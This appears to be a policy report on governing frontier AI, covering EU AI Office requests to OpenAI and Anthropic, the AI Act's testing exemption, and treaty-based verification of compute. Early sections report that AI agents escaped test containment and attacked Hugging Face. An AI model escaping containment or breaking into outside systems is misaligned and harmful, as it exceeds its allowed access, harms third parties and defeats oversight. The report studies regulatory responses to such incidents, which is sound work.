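Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. More than 30 companies around the world received requests, according to MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive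 vice-president for technological sovereignty, later confirmed that some were Chinese. The first questions covered safety and security, and the Commission later asked about transparency and copyright.

Sources disagree about when the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had already demanded information from both. On 14 October, Virkkunen told a conference in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that she did not name the companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October.

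*AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published by the European Commission on 25 November, reports that since a special meeting on 9 October, the Commission's panel of scientific advisers had contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "recent loss-of-control incidents". The AI Office probably sent a general questionnaire to many companies in August and more specific questions to these two in October. The Commission gives no exact date for the specific questions, so some may have gone out before the special meeting and others after it.

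The AI Office asked the two companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment and whether the EU had been affected. It also asked what they had changed in their risk assessments and security practices.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Stanciuc's summary, people familiar with the matter said the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. In its first four months of enforcement, the AI Office had obtained answers from foreign companies but had not announced a violation or a fine under these rules.

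### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that lawyers doubted whether the Commission could investigate the summer's incidents, because they happened during tests of models not yet on sale in the EU.

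Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such tests. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. The Act's definitions support him. A company puts a model on the market by supplying it commercially for others to distribute or use, and nobody supplied the OpenAI agents to Hugging Face.

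An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different interpretation. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected some of its European customers.

That comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but not whether the law allows it. The exemption depends on whether a model is already on the market, not on whether it has caused harm. The Act excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and breaking into another company was not the agents' intended purpose.

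Bloomberg's sources described another possible argument, that the incidents count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument looks stronger because it concerns what the companies did rather than where their agents ended up. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Virkkunen made a broader version of this argument when she told Reuters that the Act covered a model's whole lifecycle.

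The companies could reply that these duties apply only to models they sell in Europe. Much would then depend on when each model went on sale there. If a company later offered one of the tested models to Europeans, its risk assessment would have had to take the escape into account. If the model was already on sale during the tests, the exemption might not apply. Stan calls one of the two OpenAI models the company's flagship, so the Commission will presumably check which versions escaped and when Europeans could first use them.

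The incidents also happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The companies could object to a fine for conduct before that date, even though their duties already applied. That objection would not apply if a company's failure to assess risks continued after that date, which may be one reason the AI Office asked what the companies had changed since.

If the companies win this argument, the AI Office will often have to wait until a developer is ready to sell a model before it can act on a danger that appeared in testing. European regulators could then make even less use of the few months between a new ability appearing in a laboratory and an open model matching it. Companies could also keep using a powerful model internally without ever putting it on the market.

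### Relying on what companies report

The AI Office gets most of its information from the companies it regulates. They decide when to notify it of a model, write the documentation and report their own serious incidents. At the October meeting, the scientific advisers raised concerns that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so if the AI Office had asked Anthropic in July for a list of all its incidents, the company could honestly have left out the one it found in August. The threat of a fine discourages lying, but it does much less to uncover incidents a company has missed.

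The AI Office has set up channels for complaints and a secure tool for whistleblowers. It could also ask for transcripts and search them itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan, and all 36 would need more than two years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search picked out. They would have to leave most of the reading to AI, as Anthropic did.

Pisonero Hernández gives another figure, from June, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*: 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Officials have more than 30 companies to oversee, so either figure means roughly one person per company. They can concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, but a thorough investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic could still occupy much of the unit.

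The Commission gets outside help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve for two years and mostly work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The AI Office can also hire evaluators for particular cases, but it must take into account any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the past 12 months. This protects the evaluators' independence, but it may rule out some of the most experienced ones, because AI companies hire them too.

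Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact for enforcing the Act, but Yicai reported that only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. The delay has little effect on the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, because the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models directly. It matters more for the many businesses that build products on those models, because they mostly answer to national authorities. The rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

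### How much the European market is worth

The EU's AI Office has no police powers in California, so it relies on companies wanting to keep selling in Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence through its market the *Brussels effect*. Companies often follow European rules everywhere because maintaining a separate product for Europe costs more.

AI fits this pattern only in part. If OpenAI made its test environments more secure to satisfy the AI Office, people outside Europe would benefit too, since an agent that escapes can attack a computer in any country. But a company can easily label AI-generated images only for European users, or release a new model in Europe later than elsewhere.

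A company's incentive to stay in the EU depends on how much it earns there. Suppose a company makes 20% of its sales in the EU and earns a 30% profit on them. Its European profit is 6% of its worldwide turnover, twice the maximum fine, so it would lose more by leaving than by paying that fine every year. If the EU accounted for only 5% of its sales, its European profit would be 1.5% of turnover, half the maximum fine, and it might prefer to leave if it expected to be fined repeatedly. Leaving would not cancel a fine for past conduct, though the Commission could struggle to collect it from a company with no assets in the EU.

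The incentive to comply is weakest for a developer that gives its model away and has little business in Europe. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models. The Commission can send them questions, but a fine based on turnover may be hard to collect, and an order to withdraw a model would not remove the copies Europeans had already downloaded.

If the Commission ordered a model off the market, European companies would lose a tool that their foreign competitors could still use. Virkkunen has acknowledged that the most capable models come from the United States and China. An order to fix a security problem is a more believable threat because Europeans would keep access to the model.

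A foreign government can also interfere with access to a model. AFP's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June 2026 to comply with a national security order from the US Department of Commerce. Virkkunen, the EU's tech chief, responded that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk, and asked for cooperation on powerful models. Although the EU can block the sale of a model, it cannot make a company supply one that the US government has told it to withhold. American officials could presumably also try to stop a company from handing over a model's parameters.

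Governments also compete for AI investment. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri (2025) argues that regulators have to weigh the risk of regulatory arbitrage against the risk of subjecting companies to a patchwork of requirements. He expects groups of countries with similar interests to try to agree on common rules, but thinks their rivalry will make agreement difficult. A larger group would strengthen the EU's position, since a company would find it harder to give up several big markets at once.

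### How much of this depends on computing

The EU's power over foreign developers comes mainly from its market and its laws. The AI Office learned about the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic's own disclosures, then asked the companies for more information in writing. It did not need satellite images, chip tracking or signed statements from hardware. The compute threshold helps decide which companies have extra duties, but the companies measure the compute themselves.

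Computing matters more once the AI Office starts to examine a model. An evaluator in Brussels can test a model on servers in Texas over the internet, without the site visit needed to take samples at a chemical plant. The procedural rules also allow companies to send information automatically, in real or near-real time. A unit of 36 people could oversee many more models this way than by sending staff to each developer, if it could also automate much of the analysis.

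Remote evaluation depends on the company giving the AI Office the right model and working access. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it or restrict its sales in Europe. With better monitoring, the EU might have learned of the Hugging Face attack sooner, but the dispute over the testing exemption would remain. Better monitoring would also help little with a developer that never offers its model in Europe, because the AI Office could know exactly where the developer trained the model and how much compute it used and still have no power to demand a change.

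## The legal powers an international regulator would need

The EU's AI Office cannot regulate a developer that never sells in Europe, and the US government has little power over one that uses no American technology. An international regulator could cover both, but only where governments gave it authority. International law lets a state watch another from outside and control its own market, but almost any action on the other state's territory needs that state's consent.

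### What a state may do without consent

In August 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch. France objected, and the two governments took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. In 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

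Under the *Lotus* judgment, a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. It has much more freedom to apply its laws at home to conduct abroad. Turkey could try the officer because he had come to Turkey, but Turkish police could not have gone to France to arrest him. Later treaties reversed the outcome for ship collisions, and many lawyers now think a state needs a real connection to foreign conduct before it can regulate it. The EU's AI Act relies on a connection through European customers, and the American chip rules rely on one through American technology.

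A satellite can pass over a country without the consent that a drone or aeroplane would need, because under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 no state owns space and all are free to use it. In the years before the UN General Assembly adopted its principles on remote sensing in 1986, several governments wanted a right to approve pictures of their territory before anyone took them or passed them on. The principles don't include that right, but they give a photographed country access to the data at a reasonable price. They are not binding, and they cover only the monitoring of natural resources, land use and the environment, so a search for data centres falls outside them. The freedom to carry out such a search rests on the 1967 treaty and on decades of states photographing one another from orbit.

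Some treaties go further and protect this kind of observation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment to defeat them. The nuclear test-ban treaty would also let a member request an inspection based on what it learned this way. A similar clause for AI could forbid governments to disguise data centres as warehouses. The drafters would have to define concealment carefully, because even an ordinary roof hides the equipment inside a data centre, and the 1972 treaty did not require either side to change its normal construction practices.

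Inspectors, cameras and network taps all need the host country's consent. Records are a harder case because a company may hold them in one country and be subject to the laws of another. Under a 2018 law, American prosecutors can order a US cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad. Since 2021, Chinese law has barred organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A company with operations in both countries could therefore receive an order that it cannot lawfully obey. The Budapest Convention partly solves this problem by letting officials in one member state open data stored in another if someone with the legal right to disclose it agrees, but China is not a member.

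The UN Security Council can impose inspectors on a country that refuses them. It imposed weapons inspectors on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. But the United States and China can each veto such a decision, so an AI inspectorate would need the consent of both countries to work in either.

### Declaring chips and checking the list

A government can consent in advance by joining a treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the purpose, powers, governance and history of violations of several security agreements to find lessons for AI. The two most often suggested as models are the nuclear safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the convention.

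As the first step in nuclear safeguards, a state without nuclear weapons must declare the nuclear material at each facility, including its type, quantity, form and location. The IAEA compares this declaration with shipping records and its own measurements. The same bookkeeping would work for chips. If a data centre starts the year with 20,000 chips, receives 5,000 and sends 1,000 away for repair, inspectors should find 24,000. If they find 23,400, the operator has to explain what happened to the missing 600.

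Krawec proposes such an inventory for AI, which companies would submit in confidence. It would cover servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment as well as chips. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it. Voluntary reports could come sooner. Some states already send the IAEA extra trade data or report more often than they must. AI companies could similarly add incident reports and safety test results to what they publish about their models.

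Nuclear inspectors can detect missing plutonium by checking the accounts, but counting chips would not reveal forbidden training, because a chip looks the same after a month of it. The IAEA also plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn material into a bomb, which ranges from about a month for separated plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. A cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the EU threshold in three days, so monthly visits would come too late to stop the run. An AI inspectorate would therefore need instruments that record continuously.

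The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model than nuclear safeguards for deciding which countries the rules should bind, because it puts the same duties on every member. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 exempts five nuclear-armed states from compulsory safeguards, though all five have volunteered some facilities. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would cover the United States and China, the two countries an AI treaty would most need to bind.

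### Inspections on suspicion

Routine inspections cover sites a government has declared. To inspect other sites, an inspectorate needs the right to act on suspicion, and the strength of that right depends largely on the voting rules. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a *challenge inspection* of another, and the inspected state cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if 31 members vote to do so within 12 hours, so any 11 members can let it go ahead by not voting to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, at least 30 of the council's 51 members would have to approve an inspection, so 22 could block one by voting against it or abstaining.

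An AI treaty that copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections would be much harder for one state's allies to obstruct. But no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century, even when some publicly accused others of cheating. A request is a serious accusation, and a government that turns out to be wrong may face a request against itself. An inspectorate that could start its own inquiries, or choose some sites at random, would depend less on governments' willingness to accuse each other.

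The chemical timetable would also be too slow for AI. The state gets at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors arrive in the country, and they may then have to wait 108 hours to enter the site. In the meantime they can watch the exits and examine departing vehicles, which makes sense for evidence like a tank of chemicals. But an AI operator can delete logs in minutes and send a model out over a fibre-optic cable. An AI treaty would have to require operators to deposit hashes of their records beforehand, so that inspectors could detect any tampering.

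### Protecting trade secrets

Chemical companies also worried that inspectors would take their secrets to competitors. The convention therefore allows *managed access*, which lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see as long as it makes every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance by other means. The state may cover sensitive equipment, restrict a chemical test to whether a banned substance is present, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of searching them all. Governments can reject individual inspectors in advance, and a special commission deals with breaches of confidentiality.

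Managed access also allows the inspected state to log off its computers. At a chemical plant, this protects the company without hiding the chemicals, but at a data centre the inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. Inspecting a data centre also risks a larger loss, because a chemical inspector might remember part of a production process, while someone who copied a model's parameters would have the whole product.

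An AI treaty would have to specify the technical methods, such as recomputation in a shared facility, that let inspectors ask narrow questions, and the consequences if an operator hides too much. It might begin by covering only civilian data centres. Harack and colleagues conclude that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political barriers, partly because a state would have to expose the weapons.

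### Changing the rules without a new treaty

A compute threshold written into a treaty would soon be out of date. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would restrict AI development worldwide, includes specific numbers but calls them guesses, and its notes suggest that a final treaty might leave them out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly left out the details of inspections, which each country settled separately with the IAEA.

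The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for technical changes, including changes to its lists of chemicals. If the Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change binds all members, normally after another 180 days. Members first used this procedure to expand the lists after a Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents that October. Russia objected, the matter went to a full conference of members, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the proposal.

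If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls tenfold a year, it would fall about 46-fold in 20 months. A compute threshold that took 20 months to change would therefore miss most of what its drafters wanted to cover.

The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases has a stronger rule. Members can tighten the limits on gases already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries, and the new limits bind those who voted against. Adding a new gas requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Under similar rules for AI, members could lower an existing threshold by a vote, but a first limit on inference would need ratification. A treaty could also make the threshold fall by a set factor every year unless members voted to keep it unchanged.

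### Disputes and penalties

An international regulator would need a way to settle disputes when a government denies an accusation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two members can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both agree. The IAEA's safeguards agreements generally provide for arbitration, but the agency's 35-member board decides whether a country has broken its obligations. An AI body would probably need technical arbitrators as well, since a case could depend on whether unexplained computing was a hidden training run or a legitimate run that was inefficient.

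Neither the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) nor the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can fine a company or arrest anyone. The OPCW's members can suspend a state's privileges, as they did in 2021 when they took away Syria's vote because it had used chemical weapons. The IAEA's board can report a state to the UN Security Council. It reported Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions later that year. The Council could not impose sanctions on the United States or China, because either would veto them.

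Trade restrictions give a treaty more leverage. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not trade certain chemicals with countries outside it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes supporting an AI inspectorate with a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on existing export controls. Losing access to foreign chips would hurt a country that imports them much more than one that makes its own.

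A state can also leave a treaty. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In three months, a cluster of 10,000 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP three times over. An AI treaty would therefore need a longer notice period, or monitoring equipment that stayed in place after a member gave notice.

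### Three designs for a regulator

The most direct design is a body that inspects states. Belfield's version, an International AI Agency, would monitor national regulators and align their rules. Those regulators could have the power to approve large training runs in advance and demand reports on data-centre use. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the treaty proposals made since 2023 and recommends a compute threshold above which companies would have to undergo audits of their models, security and internal governance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is much stricter. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track chips, check their use and restrict dangerous research.

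In 2023, researchers worked out another approach, in which an international organisation would certify countries whose national regulators met agreed standards for civilian AI. Certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to them. Foreign officials would audit the national regulators and would rarely need to see a company's code.

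Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' regulators, and when it downgraded Mexico's in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States for more than two years. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, though it has no treaty and cannot fine anybody. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that being on the list reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

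Those examples mostly involve countries that need access to the American market or to international banks. Refusing certification to the United States would be much harder, because companies everywhere use American models and would suffer from a ban. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which products depended on AI from an uncertified country. And the organisation would rely on each regulator to be strict with companies its own government might want to help.

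In *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*, the law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2025) propose a binding convention that would cover only artificial general intelligence (AI that could match or exceed people across the full range of intellectual tasks) and the most advanced models that might reach it. The convention would govern the conditions in which companies develop these systems, with duties to report and accept verification. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published on the website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that the process of developing and deploying frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

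Under rules about process, an auditor does not have to solve the serious technical problem of judging what a model can do. The auditor can check, for example, whether a laboratory has isolated its test computers from the internet. A rule requiring that, properly enforced, might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. It would do little about a company that followed every procedure and still built something dangerous.

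Martin and Kelly suggest starting with a framework convention, which sets out general duties, and adding stricter protocols later. They suggest the leading AI states could begin without other countries. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* recommends the same two stages, with early protocols on the most urgent issues. The time between the two stages varies widely. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two and a half years after its framework convention, but took 23 years to get from the UN climate convention to the Paris Agreement.

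Martin and Kelly accept that AI would be far harder to monitor than nuclear weapons and point to the Biological Weapons Convention as a closer comparison. It has 189 members and imposes binding duties despite weak enforcement, and they think it has arguably reduced the danger considerably. But because the convention has no inspectors, the Soviet Union was able to run an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining.

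| Design | What the international body checks | Main penalty | What national law must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate over states | Data centres, chips and national declarations | Loss of chips or a report to the Security Council | Entry for foreign inspectors and compulsory records |
| Certification of regulators | Whether each country's regulator meets the standard | Import bans and loss of chips | A capable regulator and powers to restrict trade |
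| Narrow convention on development | Procedures inside the leading companies | Left to a later protocol | Duties to report and submit to audits |

### National laws and the American bills

International inspectors need national laws to give them access to private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass laws that bind the people and companies on their territory, but those laws can weaken what the government promised. When the US Congress implemented the convention in 1998, it required a warrant if the owner of a site refused entry. It also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such right, and barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the country. If Congress treated an AI agreement the same way, the president could keep inspectors out of the most important data centres.

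Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would create some of the necessary powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require developers to limit how quickly their models' capabilities grew. Companies would have to report incidents and would face civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*,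 2026). The government could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would leave testing to independent verification organisations. Two Republicans led the original FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

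These bills fit certification best because each would create a regulator that an international body could assess. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would give that body something definite to check, but the revised FRONTIER Act might leave few federal safety requirements to certify. The SAFE AI Act would also provide most of what Martin and Kelly's convention needs, since its evaluators could see how a company developed its models and whether people were still supervising the work.

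All three would give these powers to American officials or private verifiers. An international inspectorate would need further legislation to let its own staff in. It would also need permission to receive American findings, because it is a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. China and other countries with large data centres would have to make similar changes.

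### What existing UN bodies can't do

No UN body has these powers today. The General Assembly can recommend rules but cannot impose them on states. In 2025 it created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. The panel assesses evidence but does not tell governments what to do, and neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI. The IAEA's inspectors may examine nuclear material but not chips.

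The OPCW has an interest in AI because models can help people design dangerous chemicals. It published a report on the subject in March 2026 and has been consulting industry. But Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out that the OPCW cannot make a company in San Francisco submit its evaluations for outside review or reveal the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The OPCW has authority over a company only through the government of the country where the company operates, and only for what that government agreed to in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

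In September 2026 Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought it was too late to ask for a pause, but that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

A single country might not be able to stop such a treaty from being written. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recalls that in 1996 one state could block the test-ban treaty indefinitely because the negotiators worked by consensus, so Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it. However, the treaty still cannot enter into force until the states refusing to ratify it do so.

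### Surveillance, power and accountability

Inspectors who could see what chips were doing might also learn a lot about the people using them. Cloud companies' records identify their customers, and the data passing through a model can include medical notes or a dissident's messages. A government could demand this information on safety grounds and use it for something else.

Supporters of verification propose limiting what inspectors collect. Inspectors can count chips without seeing any data, store hashes instead of records, and restrict an automated inspector's answer to yes or no. A treaty could also forbid governments to use the findings for anything other than verification, much as tax authorities face restrictions on how they use the bank data they exchange.

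Rules that applied only to large clusters would also exempt small users. That exemption could shrink as small clusters became able to produce AI with dangerous abilities, because a regulator determined to stop such AI from spreading would have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses. The proposed restrictions on dangerous research raise a harder problem, because enforcing them could mean monitoring what scientists write and discuss.

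Concentrated power is a separate danger. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers an international monopoly over advanced AI, which many scholars and officials favoured for nuclear technology in the 1940s. It argues that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty. If nobody else may train a large model, inspectors can tell that a large training run outside the monopoly is illegal without reading the code. But whoever controlled the monopoly would have no rival, and a faction or government that captured it could be very hard to remove. The paper also found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a difficulty for any strict treaty.

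An inspectorate is less dangerous if it builds no AI and cannot impose penalties itself. The Lowy Institute article, which calls on Australia to fund verification research, argues that countries without leading AI companies are more credible verifiers because they have no laboratories to favour and no use for a rival's secrets. Australia is an imperfect example, as the article acknowledges, because China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Inspection teams drawn from several countries, including some that China trusts, would be more convincing.

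Even a modest inspectorate could treat people unfairly. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, and voters cannot remove their officials. In 2001, for example, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its terrorism sanctions list without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing, and his assets were frozen. The EU's highest court annulled the European measure against him in 2008, and the next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list.

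An AI company could face a similar problem if an inspectorate accused it on the basis of secret intelligence or an AI system's unexplained finding that the company had broken the rules. A fair system would let the company see at least a summary of the evidence and appeal to a body independent of the inspectors. Regular elections to the inspectorate's council and published audits of its work would also help, though they would make it answerable more to governments than to the public.

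*Governing Hyperobjects* rejects outside control altogether. Drawing on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, the essay favours rules that users develop themselves and build into software. For instance, a network of developers could use *smart contracts*, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, to release payment for computing only after a model had passed an agreed test. This would work without anyone having authority over a foreign company.

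Its weakness is that a developer can stay out of the network. A military laboratory with its own chips has no reason to accept a contract that blocks its training run, and software cannot find a data centre that never connects to it. Ostrom's own research only partly supports doing without enforcement. The successful communities she studied, such as villages that shared irrigation water, usually had clear boundaries, people who watched for cheating, and penalties that grew with repeated offences.

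There is also a less radical case for dividing authority. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping institutions to govern AI, with no single world body in charge. One might set standards while another checked chips, so a mistake or abuse by either would do less damage than one by a single world body. But companies could exploit the gaps between institutions, and a government unhappy with one institution's finding could look for another that disagreed.

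## Why states accept or refuse monitoring

An international regulator would need powers that only governments can grant. Governments have usually refused to grant such powers over weapons, even when an agreement would have saved both sides a great deal of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse because inspectors would learn too much. They find the common explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state can show that it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors in.

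### Too little access or too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms agreement has to meet two requirements. Inspectors need enough access to make secret cheating not worth the risk, but they must not learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call the conflict between these requirements the transparency-security trade-off, a term Harack and colleagues later used for AI.

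Coe and Vaynman's model has two states. One could secretly build a weapon, and the other rewards it for not doing so. Leaving out a small discount for future benefits, an agreement can deter secret cheating if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates and cheating would destroy. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than if it were punished for cheating, and k is the cost of the attempt. The part in brackets is the total chance that cheating is discovered, since a finished weapon soon becomes obvious.

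With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, the inspectors need at least a 33% chance of detecting an attempt. If the weapon would bring twice the advantage (G = 200), they need 89%. If the chance of success doubles instead, they need 88%.

An AI agreement could require demanding monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) points out that the United States and China are investing so much in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. A modest limit is easier to monitor than a ban, however. Coe and Vaynman note that cheating matters less when a state is allowed 100 nuclear weapons than when it is allowed none.

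The second requirement limits how much access the inspected state can safely give. If that access allows only a 25% chance of detection, none of the three agreements in the example is possible. But if access revealed only whether the state was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was, because the state could open its sites until detection was certain.

These results depend on the model's simplifying assumptions that each government knows what the other would gain from cheating or fighting, and that inspectors never raise a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make an agreement harder to sustain, since a state could face punishment even if it had complied. False alarms are a concern for AI because an ordinary building or an inefficient training run can look suspicious.

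### Evidence from earlier negotiations

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. It did so mostly at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's own safety, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden weapons work but also protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the latest inspection request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the 2003 war if inspections had not endangered the regime.

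Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so checking it required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

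In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their nuclear missiles. By 1972 each could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and they agreed to limits without inspections.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 needed inspections because the missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers. The United States first proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. American negotiators later proposed inspecting a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type but reveal no technical details of the others. Both sides knew that some violations could escape notice. The sensor only partly explains why they agreed, because Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their military was resisting inspections mainly to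 hide waste and incompetence.

The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but governments also had other motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as three reasons to negotiate. A government that wants an advantage might refuse a perfectly safe inspection because it expects to win the race. Coe and Vaynman reply that even this government should prefer to gain superiority more cheaply through an agreement. That reply is less convincing for AI if a government hopes for a permanent lead, because no rival is likely to concede one in a treaty.

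### Making room for an agreement

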